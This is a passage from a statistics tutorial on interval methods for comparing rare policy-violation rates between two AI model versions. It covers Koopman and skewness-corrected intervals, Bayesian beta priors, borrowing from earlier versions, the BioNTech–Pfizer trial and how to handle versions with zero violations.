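The choice of interval matters less when there are more events. Li and colleagues use data on breast cancer among women treated for tuberculosis, with 41 cases in 28,010 person-years among those examined by X-ray fluoroscopy and 15 cases in 19,017 person-years among the others. For the second rate divided by the first, Katz's interval is 0.2983 to 0.9735 and the converted Wilson interval is 0.3008 to 0.9655. For OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra (34 flags) with GPT-5.6 Sol (73 flags), Katz's interval is 0.310 to 0.700 and Koopman's is 0.311 to 0.698, if the two runs are independent.

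### The correction for skewness

Koopman's method uses the right variance at each candidate ratio, but it still compares the statistic with a symmetric normal distribution. The new version's count is far from symmetric when its expected share of the violations is small. If the true ratio is 0.113, Koopman's lower limit for Example A, the chance that 4 or more of the 16 violations come from the new version should be 2.5%, but it is 7.2%, or 4.5% by the mid-P method. The lower limit is therefore too high, and a developer who relies on it would wrongly rule out some large improvements.

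Gart and Nam worked out a correction in 1988 for the ratio of two binomial rates. Laud (2017), in *Equal-tailed confidence intervals for comparison of rates*, extended it to Poisson rates and to the odds ratio. The correction subtracts a term proportional to the estimated skewness from the test statistic. With rare violations and equal samples, this means replacing x_new − R·x_old in Koopman's equation by

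x_new − R·x_old − 0.474 · (1 − R),

where 0.474 is (1.96² − 1)/6. The correction vanishes at R = 1, where neither version is expected to have more violations than the other, so it doesn't change the test of "no change". For small R, it acts almost like removing half a violation from the new version's count. In Example A the interval becomes 0.096 to 0.979. The upper limit barely moves, and the lower one is now close to the mid-P limit of 0.093.

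The table compares the three methods. The second column of intervals is again for the case where the old version has ten times as much data (120 violations in 100,000 responses). The last three columns are for samples with expected counts of 12 and 4.

| Method | Example A | Ten times the old data | Coverage | Interval entirely above the true ratio | Interval entirely below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
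| Katz log | 0.108 to 1.03 | 0.123 to 0.90 | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Koopman | 0.113 to 0.980 | 0.128 to 0.87 | 95.4% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| Skewness-corrected | 0.096 to 0.979 | 0.107 to 0.82 | 95.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% |

Koopman's overall coverage is good, but its intervals are twice as likely to lie above the true ratio as below it. When the improvement is real, an interval that lies too high is too close to 1. The correction makes the two errors almost equal and lowers coverage by at most a tenth of a percentage point. With unequal samples, it can also move the upper limit, because a ratio of 1 no longer corresponds to a share of one half.

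The correction is largest when one count is tiny. In Laud's example of 12 events against 1 in groups of the same size, the interval for the ratio is 2.0 to 72 without the correction and 2.2 to 222 with it. Katz's interval is 1.6 to 92.

Laud considers the correction essential for rate ratios. He calculated how often the interval lies entirely below the true value over a grid of true rates, smoothed the results, and measured how much of the grid came within a tenth of the intended 2.5%. For Poisson rate ratios with 100 units of observation in each group, the share was 97.9% with the correction, 60.1% without it and 58.2% for Katz's method. Most of that grid has far more events than a safety evaluation would, but Laud also looked separately at rates below 5%. There too the corrected method was the most consistent, while the others had large regions with too many errors.

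ratesci, which Laud wrote, makes the same recommendation and adds that the uncorrected interval tends to lie too close to 1 even in large samples of equal size. This agrees with the table, although the imbalance there is modest. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the interval includes 1 can use Koopman's equation when the samples are equal. The correction matters more for a claim about how large the improvement could be.

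The skewness correction also protects against a weakness in Koopman's interval. Fagerland and colleagues rate this interval as the best of the approximate ones, but find that its coverage can be well below 95% when samples are unequal and rates are small. Suppose that the old version's rate is known almost perfectly and that the new version's expected count is only 0.17. If the new version has 1 violation, Koopman's lower limit corresponds to an expected count of 0.177, just above the true value, so the interval misses it. The new version has at least 1 violation in 15.6% of samples, so coverage is only 84%. The correction reduces the lower limit from 0.177 to 0.057 expected violations, which raises coverage to about 99%. The corrected interval has a similar problem at an expected count just below 0.057, but coverage there is still above 94%.

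### The disagreement over Katz's coverage

Published evaluations of Katz's interval contradict each other. Price and Bonett (2008), in *Confidence Intervals for a Ratio of Two Independent Binomial Proportions*, compared several methods by exact coverage and width. According to Fagerland and colleagues, Price and Bonett found that the coverage of Katz's interval was far below the nominal level, even in moderately large samples. When Fagerland and colleagues calculated the coverage themselves, they found that it was usually well above the nominal level.

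Fagerland and colleagues attribute the difference to samples in which one version has no events. Katz's formula is undefined for these samples, so they used the interval from 0 to infinity, which always contains the true ratio. When they excluded these samples instead, their results matched Price and Bonett's.

Samples with no violations are common when violations are rare. A version has no violations in 37% of samples when its expected count is 1, in 13.5% when it is 2, and in 1.8% when it is 4. How an evaluation treats these samples can therefore matter more than anything else about the method.

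Suppose that the old version has an expected count of 5 and the new one an expected count of 1. At least one of them has no violations in 37.2% of samples. The coverage of Katz's interval is then

- 97%, if those samples count as containing the true ratio;
- 60%, if they count as misses;
- 95%, if the calculation drops them and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

Only the second treatment gives coverage far below 95%, so "leaving them out" presumably means dropping the zero counts' probability from the sum, which has the same effect as counting them as misses. Koopman's interval has 96% coverage in this case and needs no such choice when only the new version has no violations. With the table's expected counts of 12 and 4, treating the zero counts as misses lowers Katz's coverage only from 97.2% to 95.3%.

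Both figures are arithmetically correct, but they treat zero counts differently. The first assumes the evaluator reports an interval from 0 to infinity whenever a count is zero, as the function documented in contingencytables' *The Katz log confidence interval for the ratio of probabilities* does. That interval is correct but useless because it excludes no values. The second counts a missing interval as a wrong one. An evaluator who expects a zero count in a third of samples should probably choose another method.

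The rule for zero counts can also give two nearly identical intervals very different coverage. Newcombe's interval uses the inverse hyperbolic sine formula above, and at low rates it equals Koopman's whenever both counts are positive. But Fagerland and colleagues found that its coverage can be very low for small rates. Newcombe's rule replaces a count of 0 with 3.84. With expected counts of 5 and 1, this rule alone reduces coverage from 96% to about 74%.

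A similar problem may affect one result in Li and colleagues' simulations. For two equal Poisson rates, they report that the converted Wilson interval's coverage averaged 93% but fell as low as 63%. Their smallest expected count was 0.5 per sample, at which both samples are empty 37% of the time. Counting those pairs as misses would give coverage of almost exactly 63%, although the paper describes giving them an interval from 0 to infinity. The low figure is therefore weak evidence against the method.

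Other simulations also suggest that Katz-type intervals cover too often when events are few. *A simulation study of regression approaches for estimating risk ratios* examined regression models whose 95% Wald intervals are also based on the log ratio, and found that coverage was too high when only 1% of people had the outcome. This was clearest with 2,500 people, 20% of them exposed, which would give about 5 events in the exposed group if exposure had no effect.

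An interval with high overall coverage can still have one limit that misses the true value too often. *Likelihood confidence intervals for misspecified Cox models* (2025) considers a hypothetical HIV prevention trial with 5,000 participants and 20 infections. With so few infections, the estimated hazard ratio depends almost entirely on how many occur in each group, as in a comparison of two counts. The upper limit of the Wald interval for the log hazard ratio should be above the true value 97.5% of the time, but this can fall to 93%.

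The binomial distribution for the share gives a shortfall of the same size if the true ratio is about 20. The shortfall comes from the limit further from 1, which is the lower limit when the new version has far fewer violations than the old one. In that case, Katz's interval too often excludes improvements as large as the real one.

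## Bayesian beta-binomial intervals

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the new version has a lower violation rate. The methods described so far can exclude "no change", but they do not give this probability. In Example A, it is about 98%, and the 95% credible interval for the ratio runs from 0.100 to 0.963. With only 16 violations in total, a different prior can move the upper limit past 1.

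### The beta prior and its posterior

The usual prior for a violation rate p is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to

p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1).

Its mean is a/(a + b), and a larger sum a + b concentrates it more tightly around that mean. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior density by the probability of the data. For x violations in n responses, that probability is proportional to p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x), so the product is

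p^(a + x − 1) · (1 − p)^(b + n − x − 1).

This is another beta density, so the posterior is Beta(a + x, b + n − x). *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) interprets a and b as extra successes and failures added to the data. Here, a is the number of invented violations and b is the number of invented harmless responses.

Two priors are common when the evaluator wants to add as little information as possible. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), makes every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), comes from Harold Jeffreys's general rule, which is designed so that the result does not depend on whether the analyst works with the rate, its log-odds or another transformation. In Example A, the Jeffreys prior gives Beta(4.5, 9,996.5) for the new version and Beta(12.5, 9,988.5) for the old one.

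### Intervals for the ratio and the difference

A computer can turn the two posteriors into intervals by simulation:

1. Draw one rate from the new version's posterior and one from the old version's.
2. Record their ratio and their difference.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the ratios. The rest span the 95% credible interval for the ratio, and the same step gives the interval for the difference.
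5. Count how often the new rate was lower. This share of the draws is the posterior probability of a fall.

With the Jeffreys prior, Example A gives intervals of 0.100 to 0.963 for the ratio and −16.6 to −0.3 per 10,000 for the difference, and a 97.9% probability that the rate fell. Either both intervals exclude "no change" or neither does, because a draw has a ratio below 1 exactly when its difference is below 0. The same draws give a probability of about 75% that the rate at least halved.

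The number of draws matters when a limit is close to 1. Bowyer and colleagues use 2,000 draws in their sample code, which leaves only 50 beyond each limit. With so few draws, the upper limit of 0.963 in Example A would have a simulation error of about 0.03, and some runs would put it above 1. A million draws take only a moment and reduce the error to about 0.001.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian framework for evaluating language models, recommends declaring a difference only when the two models' credible intervals do not overlap. This rule is stricter than checking whether the interval for the ratio excludes 1, because it does not account for how unlikely it is that the new rate is near the top of its interval while the old rate is near the bottom of its own. In Example A, the Jeffreys intervals are 1.4 to 9.5 per 10,000 for the new version and 6.6 to 20.3 for the old one.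 They overlap, although the interval for the ratio excludes 1.

### The prior as invented violations

When violations are rare, the posterior for each rate is close to a gamma distribution with shape x + a. If two independent gamma variables have the same scale, the first divided by their sum follows a beta distribution. With equal samples and the same prior for both versions, the new version's share S of the violations therefore has the posterior

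Beta(x_new + a, x_old + a).

The ratio is S/(1 − S), as before, so the evaluator can get an interval for the ratio from a beta distribution without simulation. The prior parameter b does not appear in that distribution, so a prior of Beta(1, 999), with a mean of 1 in 1,000, gives practically the same interval as the uniform prior. Only a matters, and it acts as a number of violations added to each version's count.

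The table shows the effect in Example A. The last prior is deliberately sceptical of large changes.

| Violations added to each version (a) | Rate ratio | Probability of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Jeffreys) | 0.100 to 0.963 | 97.9% |
| 1 (uniform) | 0.115 to 0.996 | 97.5% |
| 5 (sceptical) | 0.22 to 1.15 | 94.6% |

The added violations pull the ratio towards 1, since they increase the smaller count by a larger proportion. Before any data are observed, the sceptical prior gives a 95% probability that the ratio is between 0.27 and 3.7. This range may be reasonable for two similar versions, but the rate of extremist content in OpenAI's live traffic rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

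The exact limits also come from beta distributions. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* describes Clopper and Pearson's interval as essentially the uniform-prior interval with the prior information removed. In Example A, the uniform prior gives Beta(5, 13) for the share. Removing the violation that the prior added to the new version gives Beta(4, 13), whose lower limit is Clopper and Pearson's. Removing the violation it added to the old version instead gives Beta(5, 12), whose upper limit is theirs. The interval for the ratio widens from 0.115–0.996 with the uniform prior to 0.078–1.10 with the exact limits.

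Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Altham that makes the same connection for tests. Fisher's exact test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with a prior of Beta(1, 0) for one model and Beta(0, 1) for the other. If the developer hopes the violation rate fell, these priors add one violation to the new version and none to the old one. In Example A, the posterior probability that the new version is worse is 0.0384, which is the one-sided exact p-value. The uniform prior adds one violation to each version and gives 0.0245, which is exactly the one-sided mid-P value.

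This last match holds for any pair of counts from samples of equal size, so the uniform-prior interval excludes 1 exactly when the mid-P interval does. The two intervals therefore have the same coverage when the rates are equal, which is 95.4% with 8 expected violations in each version.

Statisticians disagree about which prior is the better default. Cousins and colleagues note that, to a first approximation, the Jeffreys prior gives credible intervals whose coverage most closely matches their stated level, although this result needs care with whole-number counts. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) found an average coverage of 95.1% for the Jeffreys interval with 20 observations. Cousins and colleagues also report that Geisser preferred the uniform prior because the Jeffreys prior violates the likelihood principle, which holds that only the observed data should matter. The Jeffreys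 prior depends on the sampling plan, so it changes if an evaluator samples until a fixed number of violations instead of a fixed number of responses. Other statisticians replied to Geisser that the uniform prior has problems when the probability is near 0 or 1, where small violation rates lie.

### Why a uniform prior is a strong statement about rare violations

A uniform prior hardly affects an accuracy score near 50%. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, the prior adds one success and one failure, which makes 51 of 102, still 50%.

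The uniform prior is not very plausible for a violation rate. Its mean is 50%, so an evaluator who uses it expects 5,000 violations in 10,000 responses before seeing any data. It gives only a 0.1% probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The Jeffreys prior has the same mean but puts more weight near 0% and 100%, which raises that probability to 2%.

The data soon outweigh the prior mean violation rate of one half, but the prior still adds one violation to each version's count. In Example A, this raises the new version's estimated rate from 4 to 5 per 10,000 (a 25% increase) and the old version's from 12 to 13 (an 8% increase). *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* warns that the uniform prior may be too strong for small samples when one outcome is much rarer than the other. The prior has even more influence when a version has no violations (see the next section).

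The harm done by the uniform prior's invented data depends on the comparison. With 1,000 responses per version and true rates of 2 and 1 per 1,000, the uniform-prior interval for the difference has 98.2% coverage. Agresti and Caffo's interval adds the same invented data but has 99.6% coverage, which is further from 95%. The coverages differ because the posterior is skewed, while Agresti and Caffo's interval is nearly symmetric. In Example A, the uniform-prior interval is −16.8 to −0.03 per 10,000, and Agresti and Caffo's is −16.3 to 0.3.

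The uniform prior does worse when the new version is almost free of violations. Suppose again that the old version's rate is known almost perfectly, the case in which Koopman's coverage fell to 84%. If the new version's expected count is 0.24, a single violation is enough to put the lower limit of the uniform-prior interval above the true ratio. This happens in 21% of samples, so coverage is 79%. The Jeffreys interval's coverage is 97.5% in that case but falls to about 90% at an expected count of 0.1.

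Centring the prior on a realistic rate can make the intervals worse. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) examines a beta prior with a mean of 0.001 and a + b = 10, which means a = 0.01 and b = 9.99. Because a is so small, about 90% of this distribution lies below one in a million. The paper used highest-density intervals, which contain the most probable values rather than cutting 2.5% from each end, and found low coverage for all true rates below about 1 in 100, including rates near the intended 1 in 1,000. An evaluator who wants a prior with a low mean should keep a at about 0.5 or 1 and increase b, as in Beta(1, 999).

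The two priors together also imply a distribution for the ratio of the rates, which is worth checking. Independent Beta(1, 999) priors give an 18% probability that the rates differ by more than a factor of ten. With a = 0.5 and a similarly large b, the probability is 39%, which seems high for consecutive versions of a model. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) warns that a prior with little information about one quantity can imply unintended beliefs about another.

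These priors treat the two rates as unrelated, but an evaluator who learns that the old version often breaks a rule would normally expect the new version to break it often too. *Causally Sound Priors for Binary Experiments* (2023) models this dependence for medical trials. It puts separate beta priors on the baseline risk, the treatment's efficacy and its harmful side effects. In a comparison of model versions, these three quantities would be the old violation rate, the share of old violations that the new version avoids, and the share of previously harmless responses that become violations.

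### Priors built from earlier versions

Developers usually have results from several earlier versions, and a prior can include them. Suppose five earlier versions had a total of 50 violations in 50,000 responses, or 10 per 10,000. Treating these data as equivalent to data on the new version gives the prior Beta(50, 49,950). If the new version then has 10 violations in 10,000 responses, its 95% credible interval is 7.6 to 12.7 per 10,000, compared with 5.1 to 17.7 under the Jeffreys prior. Without the earlier data, the developer would need about six times as many responses to reach this precision.

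Suppose the new version has 30 violations instead. The posterior mean is 80 in 60,000, or 13.3 per 10,000, and the interval of 10.6 to 16.4 is far below the observed rate of 30. If the old version had 10 violations in its own 10,000 responses, the interval for the ratio is 0.72 to 2.7 with this prior and 1.5 to 6.3 with Jeffreys priors for both versions. Because the first prior borrows from earlier versions, its interval includes 1 even though the observed rate tripled.

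Such priors assume exchangeability. The FDA explains that results are exchangeable if, when they are revealed without group labels, their values would not help to match them to the groups. This assumption is doubtful for AI versions because a developer changes a model on purpose and often targets the behaviour under test. The prompts and grader may also have changed. The FDA lists differences in measurement and the age of the data among the factors that affect whether earlier results are relevant.

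Medical trials more often borrow data for the control group, which corresponds to the old version here. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) describes how to build such priors from past controls. Borrowing only for the old version avoids pulling the new version's rate towards past rates, but it can still hide a regression. If earlier versions had higher violation rates than the old version, borrowing from them raises the old version's estimated rate and makes the new version look better. The gain is also limited because the new version's count stays small.

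A power prior can reduce the risk by multiplying the weight of the earlier data by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.1, the 50 violations in 50,000 responses count as 5 in 5,000. A new version with 30 violations in 10,000 responses then has an estimated rate of 23.3 per 10,000, compared with 13.3 if the earlier data had full weight.

A mixture prior discounts earlier results more when the new data conflict with them. It combines a prior based on those results with a vague one and gives each a starting weight. After the new data arrive, each weight is multiplied by the probability that its prior gave to the observed count, and the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) illustrates this with a drug trial that used a Beta(11, 32) prior for the placebo response, based on eight earlier trials. In the paper's hypothetical result, 4 of 6 placebo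 patients responded. The original prior alone would give an estimate of 30.6%, with an interval of 18.7% to 44.1%, well below the observed two thirds. In a mixture that starts with 75% of its weight on that prior and 25% on a uniform one, the weight on the original prior falls to about 47%.

The table applies a mixture prior to the earlier example, with 90% of the weight on Beta(50, 49,950) and 10% on Beta(1, 999). The estimated rates are posterior means per 10,000 responses.

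| New violations in 10,000 | Estimate with full borrowing | Weight left on earlier versions | Estimate with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 97% | 10.0 |
| 20 | 11.7 | 70% | 13.9 |
| 30 | 13.3 | 0.5% | 28.1 |

The mixture almost completely discards the earlier data when the violation rate triples, but it still understates the increase by more than half when the rate doubles. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) found a similar weakness in a simulated trial with beta priors. The choice of vague component mattered most when the prior and the data conflicted moderately. There, using Beta(0.5, 0.5) instead of a vaguer component raised the maximum false-positive rate by about 6%.

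Developers probably need a statistical test most for moderate regressions, since large ones are obvious from the counts. It therefore seems better not to borrow data for the new version in the main analysis of a safety comparison. A developer who does borrow should fix the prior in advance and also report the result with a vague prior, as the FDA recommends for informative priors.

### Simulations by Bowyer and colleagues

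Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for comparing two models on small benchmarks. In their main simulation of two independent models, they

1. drew 100 sets of true success rates, with each model's rate from a uniform distribution;
2. generated 200 datasets for each set, at each of four sample sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions;
3. calculated intervals for the difference and the odds ratio at nominal levels from 80% to 99.5%;
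4. counted how often the intervals contained the true value.

The textbook interval for the difference had coverage far below the nominal level in small samples. The interval for the odds ratio based on Fisher's exact test was too conservative, and it had no upper limit in 43.5% of datasets with 3 questions and 1.9% of those with 100. The Bayesian intervals, which used uniform priors, had excellent coverage for both measures at every sample size.

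This result favours the Bayesian intervals by construction, because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the analysis used as its prior. For any dataset, the 95% credible interval then has exactly a 95% probability of containing the true value, so the average coverage over all datasets must also be 95%, whatever the sample size. The simulation confirms that the code works, but it doesn't test how the intervals perform when true rates follow a different distribution. It also barely tests them on rare violations, because a uniform distribution produces a rate below 1 in 1,000 only once in a thousand draws on average.

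Bowyer and colleagues anticipate the objection that Bayesian results depend on the prior. They argue that a uniform prior lets the benchmark results determine the error bars, and in an appendix they test it on true rates from other distributions. For two independent models, they drew one or both rates from distributions centred on about 17%, 50% or 83%. They also tried fixed rates, the most extreme of which was 95% according to the figure captions. (The text gives 90% instead, along with gaps between the models so large that one rate would be negative, so the captions are presumably right.)

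They conclude that the coverage of Bayesian intervals is generally at least as good as that of textbook intervals and often better, especially in small samples. For a single model, the mismatch made the Bayesian intervals too wide, but this faded fairly quickly as the sample grew. This is a reasonable defence of the uniform prior for ordinary accuracy scores.

It is weaker evidence about rates near the boundary, because a success rate of 95% is a failure rate of 1 in 20, which is 50 times higher than 1 in 1,000. The comparison is somewhat more relevant than that gap suggests, since 100 questions at this rate produce about 5 failures. But the textbook interval performs poorly when failures are few, so it is easy to outperform.

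When the true rate is closer to zero, the interval can be too high rather than too wide. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 0.1% and the evaluator asks 100 questions. A single failure gives a uniform-prior 95% interval of about 0.24% to 5.4%, which is entirely above the true rate. At least one failure occurs in 9.5% of samples, so coverage is 90.5%.

### The BioNTech–Pfizer vaccine trial

The 2020 trial of BioNTech and Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine is a well-documented use of a beta prior with rare events. The first main result included about 36,500 participants, split almost equally between two groups. Of these, 8 fell ill in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. The trial measured vaccine efficacy, which is 1 minus the rate ratio.

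The trial's protocol, published by Pfizer, put the prior on the vaccine group's share of the cases, which corresponds to the new version's share of violations. The share S and the efficacy VE are related by

S = (1 − VE) / (2 − VE).

An efficacy of 30% corresponds to a share of 0.7/1.7, or 0.4118, and the protocol's prior, Beta(0.700102, 1), was chosen to have this mean. In a blog post, the statistician Stephen Senn (2021) suspects that the odd first parameter came from adjusting a uniform prior to match 30% efficacy. The arithmetic supports this, since rounding the share to four decimals gives a first parameter of 0.4118/0.5882, or 0.700102, whereas the unrounded share gives exactly 0.7. Gasparini (2024), in *On Some Modeling Issues in Estimating Vaccine Efficacy*, disagrees with Senn about the choice of prior and the final analysis, among other things.

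The prior carries only as much weight as 1.7 cases and allows for almost any result, with ratios from 0.005 to about 27. The protocol calls it pessimistic, which it is relative to the 60% efficacy the planners assumed, but it still gives a 62% probability that the vaccine reduces cases. A prior that treats both groups alike, such as the Jeffreys or uniform prior, gives 50%. A developer comparing its own models would find it harder to defend a prior that favours the new version.

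The posterior for the share is Beta(8.700102, 163). Ji and Yuan (2026), in *Lessons Learned from the Bayesian Design and Analysis*, reconstructed this model and reproduced the published 95% credible interval for efficacy, 90.3% to 97.6%, which is 0.024 to 0.097 for the ratio. They also calculated a 98% probability that efficacy exceeds 90%. They criticise the trial's report for calling the credible interval a confidence interval in one place.

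Ji and Yuan would have preferred a separate binomial model for each group, since the trial did not fix the total number of cases in the way the share model assumes. Their model gives an interval of 90.9% to 97.9%. The small difference comes from the prior, not the model. They describe their prior as flat, but their posterior, Beta(x, n − x), follows from a prior that adds no cases. When they used the same kind of prior in both models, they found identical intervals. A truly flat prior would add one case to each group and give about 90% to 97.5%.

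With 170 cases, the choice among vague priors hardly matters, even though only 8 of them were in the vaccine group. The vaccine's effect was so large that all of these intervals are far from "no change".

The trial also controlled its false-positive rate. Success required the probability that efficacy exceeded 30% to be above 99.5% at any of four planned interim analyses, or above 98.6% at the final one. Pfizer set these thresholds so that a vaccine with exactly 30% efficacy would succeed at most 2.5% of the time. According to the protocol, the actual figure was 2.1%, and the chance of success was 86.6% if the true efficacy was 60%. A developer who checks results repeatedly while sampling would need similarly strict thresholds, because each check is another chance to declare an improvement by luck.

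In Example A, the trial's prior gives a Beta(4.7, 13) posterior for the new version's share. The interval for the ratio is then 0.104 to 0.95, and the probability that the violation rate fell is 98.1%. But the probability that it fell by more than 30% is only 91%, so Example A would not have met the trial's final standard for success.

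## When one version, or both, show no violations

Example B has 5 violations in 5,000 responses from the old version and none in 5,000 from the new one, so the observed ratio is 0. Taken literally, this means that the new version never breaks the rule. But a version with a true rate of 2 per 10,000 would also have no violations in 37% of samples of this size. The interval for the ratio therefore needs an upper limit above 0, and the methods disagree about whether that limit is above or below 1. (Katz's method gives no interval when a count is zero.)

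If the two versions had the same rate, the probability that all 5 violations came from the old version would be 1/32, or 3.1%. Doubling this gives the exact conditional p-value of 0.0625, and the mid-P value is half of that, 0.031. The difference of 5 violations is 2.24 times its standard deviation of √5, so Koopman's method gives a p-value of 0.025.

### The upper limit for the ratio

With no violations in the new version, the equations for the limits are short enough to solve by hand. Koopman's equation for equal samples, (x_new − R·x_old)² = 3.84 · R · (x_new + x_old), becomes R² · x_old² = 3.84 · R · x_old. Its solutions are 0 and

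R_upper = 3.84 / x_old.

The exact upper limit is the ratio at which the new version would have none of the violations with probability 2.5%. Each violation comes from the old version with probability 1/(1 + R), so all of them do with probability (1 + R)^(−x_old). Setting this to 0.025 and solving for R gives

R_upper = 0.025^(−1/x_old) − 1.

The mid-P method counts half the probability of the observed result, so 0.05 replaces 0.025 in the formula. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the new version's share is Beta(1, x_old + 1), so the upper limit is the exact limit with x_old + 1 in place of x_old.

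The last column of the table gives the smallest number of violations by the old version at which each interval excludes 1, when the new version has none.

| Method | Ratio in Example B | Old violations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | 0.0001 to 0.61 | 4 |
| Koopman | 0 to 0.77 | 4 |
| Mid-P | 0 to 0.82 | 5 |
| Uniform prior | 0.004 to 0.85 | 5 |
| Exact conditional | 0 to 1.09 | 6 |
| Adjusted log (adds 0.5 to each count) | 0.005 to 1.64 | 9 |

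The exact interval's upper limit of 1.09 is weak evidence against an improvement, because no split of 5 violations could have brought it below 1. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson's test avoids this limitation by letting the total vary, and it gives a p-value of 0.020 for Example B.

A developer who decides in advance to test only whether the rate fell can put the whole 5% error at the upper end of the interval. The one-sided exact limit is then 0.05^(−1/x_old) − 1, the same as the mid-P limit, and 5 old violations are enough to exclude 1. Similarly, for a single rate, GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero*, a guide to the company's statistics software, explains that a standard 95% interval for a count of zero provides 97.5% confidence, because the true rate can't be below 0.

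Using the one-sided limit for whichever version turns out to have no violations breaks the guarantee. If the rates are equal and there are 5 violations in total, then in 2 of the 32 equally likely outcomes, or 6.25% of the time, the interval wrongly excludes a rate ratio of 1.

Koopman's limit has a different weakness, which becomes visible when the samples differ in size. Both formulas then include the factor n_old/n_new, and Koopman's becomes

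R_upper = 3.84 / (n_new · observed old rate).

This limit depends on the old version's observed rate but not on the number of violations behind it. It is 0.77 whether the old version had 5 violations in 5,000 responses or 50 in 50,000. The exact limit is 1.09 with the smaller sample and 0.77 with the larger one, and it would fall to 0.74 with unlimited old data.

Koopman's upper limit is about right when the old rate comes from plenty of data, but it is too low when there are only 5 old violations. If the true ratio were 0.77, Koopman's limit in that case, all 5 violations would come from the old version 5.8% of the time, more than twice the intended 2.5%. The skewness correction, which improved the lower limit in Example A, makes the upper limit worse here by lowering it to 0.71.

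### The difference in Example B

All the methods for the difference give an answer when one count is zero.

| Method | Difference per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Wald | −18.8 to −1.2 |
| Yates | −20.8 to 0.8 |
| Agresti–Caffo | −20.4 to 0.4 |
| Newcombe | −23.4 to −0.4 |
| Score | −23.4 to −2.3 |
| Melded | −23.3 to 0.4 |
| Uniform prior | −21.8 to −0.9 |
| Jeffreys prior | −21.1 to −2.1 |

The Wald, Newcombe, score and Bayesian intervals all indicate a fall. The Wald interval's main fault here is its lower limit, which excludes a fall from 20 per 10,000 to zero even though an old version with a true rate of 20 per 10,000 would have 5 or fewer violations in 6.7% of samples. The other intervals all include a fall of that size.

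The score interval excludes zero by a wider margin than the Wald interval does. When the new version has no violations and the old one has between 4 and 7, the score method's upper limit is −(x_old − 3.84)/n, where x_old is the old version's violation count and n is the size of each sample. With 5 old violations and 5,000 responses per version, the limit is a fall of 1.16 violations per 5,000 responses, or 2.3 per 10,000. At that limit, the best-fitting expected counts are 2.5 for the old version and 1.34 for the new one. They add up to 3.84, so the standard error of the difference in counts is √3.84, or 1.96, compared with √5, or 2.24, in the Wald formula.

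The melded interval includes zero because it always agrees with the exact conditional interval. Its upper limit is 0.4, so the new version could be worse by at most 1 violation in about 22,000 responses. Every method except Yates's puts the largest possible increase below 1 in 20,000, whether or not its interval includes zero.

### Adding a constant to each count

The traditional way to rescue Katz's method is to add a small constant to each count. Walter's adjusted log interval adds half a violation to both versions (and half a response to each sample size, which makes no difference with 5,000 responses). In Example B the counts become 0.5 and 5.5:

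1. The log ratio is log(0.5/5.5) = −2.398.
2. The standard error is √(1/0.5 + 1/5.5) = 1.477.
3. The limits for the log ratio are −2.398 ± 1.96 × 1.477, or −5.293 and 0.497.
4. Converting back gives 0.005 and 1.64.

The variance in the second step is 2.18, and the half violation added to the new version's count accounts for 2 of that. More than 90% of the variance therefore comes from a number the statistician chose, and other choices give very different intervals.

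| Constant | Estimated ratio | Interval | Old violations needed to exclude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.00004 to 10.2 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.005 to 1.64 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.020 to 1.38 | 7 |

A smaller constant makes the upper limit much higher, even though it changes the data less. As the constant shrinks, the estimated log ratio moves away from 0 slowly, while the standard error grows like one over the constant's square root. No constant makes the interval for Example B exclude 1, because the lowest possible upper limit is 1.36, at a constant of about 1.5.

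Fagerland and colleagues point out that the adjusted log interval excludes the observed ratio when one version has no violations. In Example B the observed ratio is 0, and every lower limit in the table is above 0. If the new version's true violation rate were also 0, all three intervals would miss the true ratio. The problem is worse for Newcombe's inverse hyperbolic sine interval, which replaces a count of 0 with 3.84. It runs from 0.22 to 2.67, so it excludes any fall of more than 78%.

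These misses can be very common. Suppose the evaluator knows the old version's rate almost perfectly and adds 1 to the new version's count. The lower limit then corresponds to at least 0.14 expected violations, even when the new version shows no violations. If the true expected number is 0.1, the interval misses it in every sample. If the evaluator adds 0.5 instead, the interval always misses expected numbers below 0.03.

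### Findings from meta-analysis

Most of the research on these constants comes from meta-analysis, which pools the results of several medical trials. Trials of rare side effects often have no events in one group, and software commonly adds 0.5 to the counts to make the calculation possible. According to *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for medical reviewers, this usually biases a trial's estimate towards no difference and overstates its variance, so the pooled result gives the trial too little weight. The bias and the larger variance both appear in Example B, where adding 0.5 moves the estimated ratio from 0 to 0.09 and produces the widest interval for the ratio of any method in the earlier table.

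A fixed constant also favours one group if the groups differ in size. Deeks and colleagues report that Sweeting, Sutton and Lambert studied alternatives in 2004. One makes each group's constant proportional to the reciprocal of the other group's size, and Sweeting and colleagues preferred it to 0.5 for unbalanced trials. When the groups are equal in size, it adds 0.5 to each, so the result is the same. Another bases the constants on the pooled effect in trials that had events in both groups, so it can't be used without such trials.

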